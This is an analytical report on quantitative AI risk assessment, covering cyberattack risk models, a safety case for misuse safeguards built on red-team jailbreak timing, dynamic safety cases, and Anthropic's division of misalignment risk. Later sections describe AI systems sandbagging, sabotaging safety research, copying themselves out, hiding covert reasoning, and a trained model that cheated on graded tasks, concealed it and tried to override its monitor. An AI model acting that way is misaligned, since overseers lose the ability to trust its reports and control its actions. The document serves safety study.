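Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose a different structure, the Bayesian network, which is a diagram with a node for each uncertain factor and arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values its causes can take. In a case study on phishing, they consider how AI makes messages more realistic and better targeted, helps attackers send more of them, and improves defences. They turn these effects into measurable variables and combine them into an estimate of risk. They aim to show how a developer could set a threshold, but do not propose a particular one.

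A network can represent a cause that affects several steps, such as attacker skill. Suppose an attack has two steps, getting in and taking control, and half of all attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers succeed at each step 80% of the time, and the rest succeed 20% of the time. Half of all attackers then get in, and 68% of those go on to take control, because most of them are skilled. A chain with these two numbers gives the correct probability of completing both steps, 0.5 × 0.68 = 34%.

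Then an AI tool lets unskilled attackers get in 80% of the time, but doesn't help them take control. A chain that keeps the 68% chance of taking control after getting in gives 0.8 × 0.68 = 54%. The correct answer is 40%, because half of the attackers who get in are now unskilled and usually fail to take control. An expert could fix the chain by lowering 68% to 50%, but only if they noticed the problem. A network with a node for attacker skill makes the correction automatically.

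Analysts can also use networks to reason backwards from evidence. In the original example, learning that an attacker got in raises the chance that they are skilled from 50% to 80%. In their workshop paper on open problems, Jackson and colleagues say the two main advantages of networks are that they can be updated with new evidence and that they make the causes explicit. A developer could update the whole analysis when a red team or a real incident reveals something about one node.

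The main cost is the size of the tables. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and a node with ten needs 1,024. Analysts can shrink a table by assuming a simple rule. If an attacker has two independent ways to get in, with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44

This rule requires only ten numbers for ten routes. It normally includes an extra term for unlisted routes, which serves as a residual branch. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity. If unlisted routes had a 10% chance of working, the answer would be 0.50 instead of 0.44.

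The arrows in a Bayesian network also cannot form a loop, so a single network cannot show how successful attacks lead companies to improve their defences, which makes later attacks less successful. An analyst could build a copy of the network for each month and connect the copies in order, but this would require many more estimates.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues also build their models as Bayesian networks, so the two proposals are more similar than they appear. But each attack step in their networks depends only on the step before it and a benchmark score. They acknowledge that the networks can calculate the chance of a successful attack but cannot be used to answer some other questions, such as how success at one step changes the chance of success at another.

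### Asking about the total instead

A developer could instead ask experts to estimate the total damage a new model would cause. This might be more accurate, because experts can allow for how one factor changes another, whereas a step-by-step model multiplies the factors as if they didn't affect one another. For example, if attacks become more profitable, more criminals will join in, companies that lose money will spend more on defence, and the easiest victims will run out.

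Murray and colleagues recognise part of the problem. Splitting an attack into finer steps means committing to particular routes, and some real ones will be missing. Experts may also picture different routes at different steps, so that the product of their estimates describes no attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues still favour splitting because narrow questions are easier to answer, and the answers show which steps matter most and where experts disagree. These are good reasons to build the chain, but they don't show that its overall estimate is more accurate.

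*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) uses both approaches to estimate the damage from worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Halstead and Righetti built a model from attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. They also surveyed security experts and successful forecasters about the total. The survey asked respondents to assume that AI had made the ability to write elite exploits widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the expected yearly damage was two to five times higher, at tens of billions of dollars, and their median probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

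Answers to that last question estimate the probability of a disaster of a stated size, which Murray and colleagues' chain does not. But the survey was only a pilot, and nobody yet knows which method predicts better.

The easiest improvement is probably to ask the same experts to estimate both the individual steps and the total directly. If they agree on every step but their direct estimates are still ten times the chain's total, the chain is missing something they consider important, and the developer can ask them what it is.

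### How well benchmarks predict attacks

Benchmark tasks differ a lot from real attacks on companies. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether an AI can deceive people, yet the largest increase in the study was in phishing. The simulated experts based this estimate mostly on their general impression that AI could write personalized emails and research its targets, and only a little on the benchmark score.

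In discussion, some of the human experts doubted that a lack of technical ability was what kept criminals out of ransomware. New recruits also need contacts and a reputation, and one gang demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts disagreed strongly about whether an AI that is good at coding would also be good at negotiating a ransom.

Even turning a benchmark score into a level of ability is awkward. Barrett, Murray and colleagues ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best agent in the BountyBench results they used had solved five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. But the agent had failed 12 of those 14 tasks and solved three that were much harder.

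Barrett, Murray and colleagues agree that controlled trials comparing attackers with and without AI would be better evidence. But trials are expensive, nobody can run one on a hostile state's top hackers, and they can test only AI that already exists, whereas benchmarks allow estimates for future models. The researchers also told the experts to consider what else an AI could probably do if it could solve a given task, since an AI with one ability tends to have related ones.

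Developers rely on similar evidence. According to Jackson and colleagues, Meta's safety framework links automated attacks on well-protected companies to an AI's ability to complete complex hacking puzzles at a professional's level. The method of Murray and colleagues at least requires experts to estimate how much evidence a puzzle provides and to give a range. If the puzzles have little to do with the attack step, that range should be very wide.

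### Errors that move together

The simulation of the three-step chain varied each value independently, as did the random draws in the release game of Landolt and colleagues. Ten components form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), any of which might be correlated, and few experts would agree to estimate a correlation for every pair in addition to the other values.

Ignoring correlations can change both the estimated total and its range. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI barely helps criminals, who make 200 attempts and succeed 5% of the time, and a 50% chance that it helps them a lot, so they make 800 attempts and succeed 15% of the time. Multiplying the average number of attempts (500) by the average success rate (10%) gives 50 successes. But the two cases produce 10 and 120 successes, which average 65. Murray and colleagues say their models leave out the link between the chance of success and the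 number of attackers.

The models account for some other dependencies. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and the benchmark score affects many components. In each draw, the simulation also takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together.

A developer could check whether the remaining correlations matter, without estimating them, by running the simulation a second time with all the values high or low together. In the three-step example, the range would widen from $3–21 million to about $1.5–35 million, and the average would rise from $10.4 million to about $13 million. If the release decision is the same in both runs, positive correlations between the steps are unlikely to change it.

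The largest shared error may come from the tests. A model might score poorly because the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit its abilities, or because it deliberately underperformed. Every benchmark-based component would then be too low in all nine scenarios. This is another common-cause failure, and Murray and colleagues expect that including it would affect the result more than any other number in the analysis.

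### Comparing the models with real attacks

No one has yet shown that these models predict real losses. Little data connects particular losses to AI, and both AI and criminals' habits change quickly, so it is hard to tell why losses rise or fall. Murray and colleagues would like to publish predictions before controlled trials and then compare them with the results. They also predict that once AI masters BountyBench, each ransomware gang will carry out noticeably more attacks that both steal and lock data. Security companies could check this prediction.

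Jackson and colleagues describe two incidents that can be roughly compared with the simulated experts' predictions. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. The simulated experts had expected AI to hinder a state's best hackers slightly. The campaign is some evidence against this, because a group that found AI a hindrance would probably not have given it most of the work. It isn't proof, since the group might have done as well without AI and may not have been among the state's best.

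In the other case, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The simulated experts had predicted that AI would affect the number of attempts per attacker less than it would affect other components. One criminal's attacks are not enough evidence to judge that prediction, but police and insurers could test it by counting attacks per gang before and after a new model's release.

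### Using the estimates for a release

The models compare the damage when attackers have unrestricted use of the AI with the damage when they have no useful AI. A developer deciding on a release needs the marginal risk instead. In the invented example, yearly damage is $10 million without AI and $21.6 million if attackers have the new AI model. If AI models already available have raised the damage to $18 million, the release adds at most $3.6 million, not $11.6 million.

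Safeguards reduce the added damage further. Barrett, Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets round the safeguards, but they leave this factor out of their own models because determined attackers can usually get round them. If the developer's safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, the added damage falls from $3.6 million to about $0.4 million. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can remove the safeguards and the figure returns to $3.6 million.

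The estimate would still cover only one scenario. The nine scenarios together don't cover all cybercrime, because the researchers had to define each one narrowly enough to estimate its steps. They also left out kinds of attack that only AI makes possible, which have no baseline to multiply.

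## A safety case for misuse safeguards that is updated after release

The models of AI-assisted cyberattacks leave out safeguards because determined attackers can usually get round them. But getting round them takes time, and some people will give up before they succeed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), converts this delay into an estimate of yearly harm. It also covers what a developer should do if the estimate rises after release.

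The safety case is written for a hypothetical developer that runs an AI assistant on its own servers. The developer's tests show that without safeguards the assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm, so it can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise holds that a developer can rely on a model's inability only until the model gains the dangerous skill, after which the safety case has to rest on safeguards.

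The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not add more than a threshold T to the expected large-scale harm. The paper does not give T a value, but it could be a number of deaths or dollars a year. The case covers "novices", people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer also has to show that the assistant could exceed T only by helping novices along one particular route. The evidence for this is expert judgement of the assistant's capability tests.

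### Measuring the time that safeguards cost

The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and uses separate programs to block suspicious questions and answers. The developer also checks users' identities, bans repeat offenders, pays people who report weaknesses, and updates its defences every 24 hours.

To test the safeguards, experts write a set of requests that represents the work a malicious novice would need done. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers. For each red-teamer, a curve plots the number of requests completed against the time spent evading safeguards.

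The developer tests bans separately, because repeatedly banning the red team would slow the main test and make its results erratic. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned but lets them keep their accounts. It then adds the time it would have taken to get a replacement account, which a second red team measures. Finally, the developer combines the curves into one estimate of the delay a novice would face.

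### From lost time to yearly harm

Clymer and colleagues calculate expected yearly harm as:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. Experts estimate *a*, *D*, *f(t)* and the chance of success without the assistant. They use capability tests to estimate the chance of success with an unprotected assistant.

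The red team's results then shift that last curve. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant needs one month to reach a certain chance of success, and evading the safeguards would take another month. With safeguards, the novice needs two months to reach the same point. The developer calculates the harm with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the harm in a world where it did not release the assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected one. This must be a slip, since the definitions call for the curve without AI help.)

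The paper gives no values for *a*, *D* or the success rates. The settings behind its graphs are in an interactive version online. As an invented example, suppose there are 10 attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people. Each month of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant and 0.4 points with an unprotected one. Evading the safeguards takes as long as the work itself, so a safeguarded assistant adds only 0.2 points a month.

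| Time spent | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with it, unprotected | Success with it, safeguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Average | | 0.27% | 1.08% | 0.54% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 27 | 108 | 54 |

The safeguarded release adds 54 − 27 = 27 expected deaths a year, and a release without safeguards would add 81. If T is 40, the developer can release the assistant only with its safeguards. The safeguarded release stays within T as long as evading the safeguards takes at least 61% as much time as the work itself.

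The formula assumes that novices keep using the assistant however much the safeguards slow them down, so very strong safeguards would appear to make the world safer than no release at all. In practice, novices would stop using the assistant and work without it. The developer should therefore treat any negative result as zero.

### What happens if the safeguards fail

A released model may have millions of users, compared with the few dozen people who may be on a red team. Any user could find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards for almost any request, and post it online. The example developer therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps testing after release, with red-teamers who also search the internet for new techniques. If it predicts from these tests that the risk will exceed T, it corrects the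 problem within a month by improving the safeguards or, if necessary, restricting access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a release in which the safeguards suddenly fail completely. Users partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace possible without safeguards. Because attempts take a long time, successes increase gradually. In the paper's example, the risk takes three months to exceed T.

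The three months start when the jailbreak appears. In the safety case's claims, the one month starts when the developer identifies the problem, which leaves about two months to notice it. The possible outcomes in a year form a small tree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of a serious jailbreak, a 90% chance of noticing it within two months, and a 95% chance of then correcting it within another month.

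| Branch | Calculation | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still holds | 1 − 0.5 | 50% | Release and testing continue |
| Repaired in time | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 | 43% | The developer recalculates the risk with the new safeguards or access rules |
| Repaired too late | 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) | 7% | The risk exceeds T until the repair |

"Too late" means that expected harm is running above the yearly limit, not that an attack has happened. The paper itself assigns no probabilities to these branches. It claims that the developer will respond within a month and cites the developer's own policy, which is weak evidence that people will carry it out on time. Clymer and colleagues also suggest practice drills before release, which would be better evidence because the developer could time them.

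Anthropic has had a failure that lasted much longer than two months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the company's August 2026 risk report, the programs meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its rating for this kind of risk after finding it. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the added danger was probably limited. But red-teamers testing the public product, however skilled, would not have found the gap.

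Some harms happen too fast for this method. If a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, a response that took a month would come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

### Why published weights are different

The "repaired in time" branch disappears once the weights are published, because the developer can no longer patch the model or restrict access. In the invented tree, that branch's 43% moves to "repaired too late", which rises to 50%. The true figure would probably be higher, because users can retrain their own copy to remove its refusals without being monitored. Theft of the weights would have the same effect.

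Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute calling such models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse". Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In October 2026, AISI found that this worked well for openly available models of proteins, but that further training could undo it.

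Clymer and colleagues leave published weights out of their safety case, but they mention a possible argument that open models might help society defend itself enough to offset the danger. In the invented example, an unprotected release leads to 108 expected deaths a year, and the limit is 27 + 40 = 67. By their formula, the release would have to improve society's defences enough to cut expected deaths by at least 38%. The developer would also need good evidence of that improvement before publishing the weights, since it could not reverse the decision if the improvement never came.

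### Dynamic safety cases

The idea of updating a safety case from live measurements comes from aviation research. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) trace it to their earlier work, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, which proposed linking monitoring to changes in the safety argument. They mainly want to catch "practical drift", in which staff relax a precaution to save time, nothing bad happens, and they relax another, so the margin of safety shrinks while the system still seems safe.

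Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that steers itself along the ground using a camera and a neural network. An indicator specifies a quantity to measure, a limit, and a period or number of events over which to measure it. One indicator allows at most one sideways runway overrun in a million taxi operations. Overruns are too rare to give much warning, so Denney and Pai also give each safeguard its own indicator, such as how often the camera system fails to switch off when it should. These failures show up long before an overrun does, and the analyst can use them to recalculate the probability of an overrun.

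An AI developer needs early indicators for the same reason, since it can't wait for a mass-casualty attack to learn that its estimate was wrong. For the invented release, the indicators might be:

| Indicator | Trigger | Part of the argument to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent evading safeguards, compared with time spent on the work | Falls below 75% | Estimated harm with safeguards |
| Share of conversations that the blocking programs check | Falls below 100% | Claim that the safeguards are in place |
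| Known attempts in a year | Reaches 12 | Assumed number of attempts |
| Time taken to fix a weakness in a drill | Exceeds one month | Claim that repairs will be in time |

The first trigger is above the break-even point of 61%, so the developer has time to act before the risk exceeds T. An indicator like the one in the second row could have revealed Anthropic's gap within a day.

Reopening one part of an argument often affects others. For example, a new jailbreak changes the estimated delay, which in turn changes the estimated yearly harm and the time available for a repair. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this a "ripple effect" and warns that it is hard to trace in poorly organised documents.

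Makers of self-driving vehicles already have a standard for monitoring safety cases after release, UL 4600. It requires continuous tracking of indicators that show whether the safety case is still valid, and action when an indicator crosses its limit, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024). AI developers' commitments are vaguer. Under one framework, the company may update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that there is no explanation of what would make an update necessary.

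*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found a similar omission. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and self-awareness to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state how long the case was valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. Some of the abilities that DeepMind argued the model lacks also make a product more useful, so the developer will probably be working to add them.

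### How reliable the inputs are

The safety case assumes that red-teamers are on average more capable than malicious novices. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them bonuses for success, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company. These precautions are sensible, but average skill matters less once people share techniques. If one user in a million finds a universal jailbreak and posts it, novices need only the skill to copy it. The formula treats attempts as independent, so it doesn't account for common-cause failures such as a shared jailbreak, which only the continued testing can detect.

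Real tests suggest that finding a jailbreak takes little time compared with an attack. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its experts needed about 40 times as long to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, but the time rose only from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Even ten hours is about 6% of a month's full-time work, far below the 61% that the invented release needs. A novice would take longer than an expert, and daily updates might force attackers to start again. The safety case would still depend heavily on those updates and on bans.

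Novices may also be the wrong group to study. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report's five biological cases involved researchers whose work could have aided weapons development. This doesn't prove that the researchers meant harm, but a developer should not assume that only novices will try to misuse its model.

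The experts' estimates may matter even more than the red team's. In the invented example, the release appears to add 27 deaths because the experts think a month of unaided work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. If they said 0.2 points, the release would appear to add none, and if they said 0.05, the added deaths would just exceed T. Experts who try to be cautious by overestimating what novices can do without AI would make the release look safer, because they would raise only the baseline.

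The assumed number of attempts is just as important. In the formula, this number is the same whether or not the assistant is released. If releasing it raised attempts from 10 to 13 a year, expected deaths would rise from 54 to 70, which is 43 above the baseline and over the limit.

Estimates for real threats are also unstable. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to convert capability test results into yearly risk. In one scenario, AI helps with planning an attack and raises the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. In the report's summary, this raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0% and adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. In the web summary, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 additional expected deaths.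 The two versions imply about 1.4 million and 2 million deaths per additional epidemic, respectively.

Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They think an uncertain model is usually better than none, but warn that combining many cautious assumptions could lead to false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

### Use and criticism

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one path that developers would have to adapt, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites the paper. Anthropic has published a risk report with a section on the availability of universal jailbreaks and how the company fixes them, both of which the method requires developers to track. But an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that few developers had adopted safety cases and that experts disputed whether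 they suited general-purpose AI. Even leading companies often had no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents, and a dynamic safety case requires one.

Feakins and colleagues include the paper in their criticism of AI safety cases and note that none of the work they list had gone through formal peer review.

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* objects to making safety cases companies' main publication, although Clymer is also affiliated with Redwood. It argues for risk reports that collect the evidence on both sides, because writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of defending a model, especially if the company would release it anyway. It also gives the main counterargument, that developers should have to show that a release is safe, and that a company can avoid finding evidence of danger by not looking. A developer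 using the method of Clymer and colleagues could partly address both concerns by publishing its red-team times and each recalculated estimate, including any that rise.

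## Anthropic's August 2026 division of misalignment risk

A safety case for misuse safeguards addresses danger from users. The model itself could also be dangerous if training leaves it with aims or habits that its developer did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. In Section 2 of its *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that also disclosed the missing filters on contractors' chats, Anthropic splits this risk into branches and rates them in words.

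In the scenario, a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. This includes falsifying the results of safety research, but not making an honest mistake. The assessment covers Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's top released model at the time, and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model kept for internal use.

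### The earlier reports

Anthropic first tried the format in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the models then in use at very low but not fully negligible. It defined sabotage as actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people.

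The pilot started from three general claims about one model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. The company did not think this was enough, so it also examined each of nine pathways from sabotage to catastrophe.

Bowman came to think that the three usual kinds of safety argument were inadequate for current models. A developer can argue that a model is unable to do serious harm, is not inclined to, or could not get past the controls. But models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them, so developers could no longer rely on the first argument alone.

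In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 used four general claims and eight pathways. Three of these claims were that experience with earlier models and the incentives in training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, that alignment tests had found none, and that the model could not have undermined those tests. The report rated the risk "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic also rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low", but higher than for previous models, and thought it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.

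All these reports relied on general claims backed up by a list of pathways. The August report kept the list and added a formula.

### Dividing the total

Anthropic calls a computation misaligned if it meets two conditions. A reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the document that describes how Claude should behave, and it could influence what the model produces. A scheme that never shows in the model's written reasoning still counts. Total risk is the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, after subtracting whatever the safeguards prevent:

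Total risk = harm through eight listed pathways + harm through unlisted pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

In the first two pathways, the model weakens safety research by holding back effort in general or by spoiling particular projects. In the next two, it helps future misaligned models by hiding flaws in code or corrupting their training data. In the fifth and sixth, it might copy itself to outside computers or keep running inside Anthropic without permission. In the last two, it could undermine research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

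The unlisted pathways are a residual branch. The third term covers misalignment that a person or another AI has introduced on purpose.

Anthropic then splits the harm through the listed pathways again:

Harm through listed pathways = harm from known misalignment + harm from unknown pervasive misalignment + harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment

Misalignment counts as known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. The two unknown branches include only severe misalignment, meaning misalignment that could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

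Each of the three is a product. Writing P for the probability that the misalignment occurs, H for the expected harm if it does, and U for the fraction of that harm left after mitigation:

Risk from one kind of misalignment = P × H × U

So the tree follows the ordinary rules of multiplying along a path and adding across paths. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long commentary on the document, calls these steps accounting identities. They are true by definition, and he doubts they are much use unless somebody can measure the terms. Anthropic fills them in as follows:

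| Branch | P, chance it occurs | H, harm if it occurs | U, fraction left after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, in one rating with H (Claim 4) | Low, in one rating with P (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unlisted pathways | Low overall (Claim 7) | No separate rating | No separate rating |
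| Deliberately engineered | Low overall (Claim 8) | No separate rating | No separate rating |

None of the eight claims contains a number. H is unrated for pervasive misalignment, but it is probably the largest of the three H values, because a model misaligned across most of its work could use several pathways at once. Anthropic is relying on P being tiny in that case.

Underneath these factors is an argument tree, in which four sub-claims support Claim 3, for example.

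### The arguments for the ratings

For Claim 2, Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour it has seen is worrying but not catastrophic. Its models sometimes do things they shouldn't to finish a task, but it has found no sign that they have aims beyond that. It cautions that sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, is hard to detect. It also notes that, when the report came out, it had not reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during a security test at AISI.

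Claim 3, that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, has four arguments behind it:

- Earlier models with similar training showed no such misalignment.
- Models that researchers deliberately trained to be pervasively misaligned were not subtle about it.
- Misbehaviour in use that had never appeared in training would be surprising.
- Alignment tests gave the problem many chances to appear, and it didn't.

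Anthropic thinks each of these arguments makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". The arguments overlap a good deal, since most of them rely on the company being able to see the misbehaviour, so combining them adds less confidence than combining independent arguments would. Anthropic had also become less confident in the second argument after failures at OpenAI led to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

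The arguments for Claim 4 are similar but weaker, because rare behaviour is easier to miss. Anthropic also thinks that causing a catastrophe would require a model to get so many things right that current models would fail at some point.

An experiment in the same report illustrates context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to chase reward. According to Mowshowitz, the model cheated more often when there was a score or a grader, but still seemed well aligned when there was neither. In one set of impossible coding tasks, it cheated much less if the researchers described the exercise as a test for cheating. When they told it that they would check, it often tried to hide what it had done or to override the monitor. Researchers produced this model on purpose, so the experiment is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it does show that a test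 can give a reassuring result because the model has recognised the test.

Claim 5 covers what happens after a model starts to misbehave. For most harm from internal use, Anthropic's argument is a chain of four steps. The model would have to try many times, some attempts would happen where the company is monitoring, the monitoring would catch at least one of them, and staff would then fix the problem.

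Invented figures show how much the first step contributes. Suppose half of all attempts happen in monitored places and the monitor catches 30% of those, so that each attempt has a 15% chance of detection. If the model tries 20 times, the chance of catching it at least once is:

1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%

If the model tries only twice, the chance of catching it is 28%. Monitoring that misses many attempts can therefore be good enough against a model that keeps trying, provided each attempt has an independent chance of detection. If one trick gets past the monitor every time, the 20 attempts are no easier to catch than one. Mowshowitz also doubts that dangerous misbehaviour would necessarily look different from the milder kind that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

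He rejects Claim 6 outright. If pervasive misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, then the tests and monitoring have already failed, so there is little reason to expect the same company to contain the harm. Expecting containment ignores this condition, which is a common mistake. The relevant U is the fraction of harm left when the model has already evaded detection, and it should be much higher than the fraction left in ordinary cases. Anthropic has made some allowance for this, since it calls mitigation only "somewhat likely" here.

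### One assumption under several branches

Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, does not appear in the formula. A covert capability is an ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain its models. The evidence for the claim is that the models do badly in tests of reasoning without writing their thoughts down, leaving things out of the reasoning they do write, disguising their actions, and choosing when to act.

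Almost everything else depends on this claim. When Anthropic argues that it has looked for a problem and found nothing, the argument works only if the model couldn't have hidden the problem. A model with strong covert capabilities could seem harmless in training (Claim 3), behave well in tests and badly elsewhere (Claim 4), and avoid the monitoring (Claims 5 and 6). The reassurance about known misalignment in Claim 2 also rests partly on finding no sign of hidden aims. Strong covert capabilities would therefore be a common-cause failure, a single fault that could undermine several claims at once.

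The invented figures below show how much this could matter. H, the expected number of catastrophes, is the same in both columns.

| Branch | P × H × U if Claim 1 is true | P × H × U if Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 | 1 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0090 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0002 | 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0024 |
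| Listed pathways together | 0.0009 | 0.0122 |

If Claim 1 fails, the risk is almost 14 times as high, although no single factor rises more than tenfold. The pervasive branch grows the most because two of its factors get worse together.

Anthropic thinks only that strong covert capabilities are unlikely. If "unlikely" means 10%, the overall figure is:

0.9 × 0.0009 + 0.1 × 0.0122 ≈ 0.0020

This figure is more than double what it would be if Claim 1 were certain, and about 60% of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false. Averaging each factor before multiplying would give only 0.0016, because it ignores correlations between the factors, the same error as in the cyberattack models. It is safer to make Claim 1 the first fork in the tree and estimate every other factor twice, once assuming Claim 1 is true and once assuming it is false.

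A Redwood Research blog post written before the August report suggests that the connection could be even tighter. A model with coherent misaligned goals may need strong covert capabilities to keep training from exposing and removing those goals. In the extreme case, both unknown branches would be zero whenever Claim 1 is true. The invented total would then fall to 0.0014, but nearly nine-tenths of it would come from the possibility that Claim 1 is false, so almost the whole assessment would depend on the judgement about Claim 1.

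Redwood Research also doubts that the judgement is well supported. Anthropic had concluded, with moderate confidence, that Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. It based this on what Redwood Research calls a reliability claim, in which a developer argues that its tests would have found a problem if there were one. Redwood Research argues that such claims are not strongly supported by capability tests or by auditing games, in which investigators try to find a flaw that colleagues have planted in a model. It would like developers to justify more carefully how likely they thought covert capabilities were before any testing.

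Anthropic concedes much of this. It accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did, and it lists four limitations:

- The models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.
- Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.
- Models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

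Three of the four are ways a model could look safer than it is. Mowshowitz thinks the other one, sudden change, deserves more emphasis. A model smart enough to see that a failed attempt would expose it may wait long after it becomes able to act, until it expects to succeed. People often do this when they have only one chance. In that case, a clean record for earlier models, one of the four arguments for Claim 3, would be weaker evidence than it looks.

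### Why the rating rose to "low"

According to Anthropic's claims, the risk through the eight pathways is very low. The company nevertheless raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

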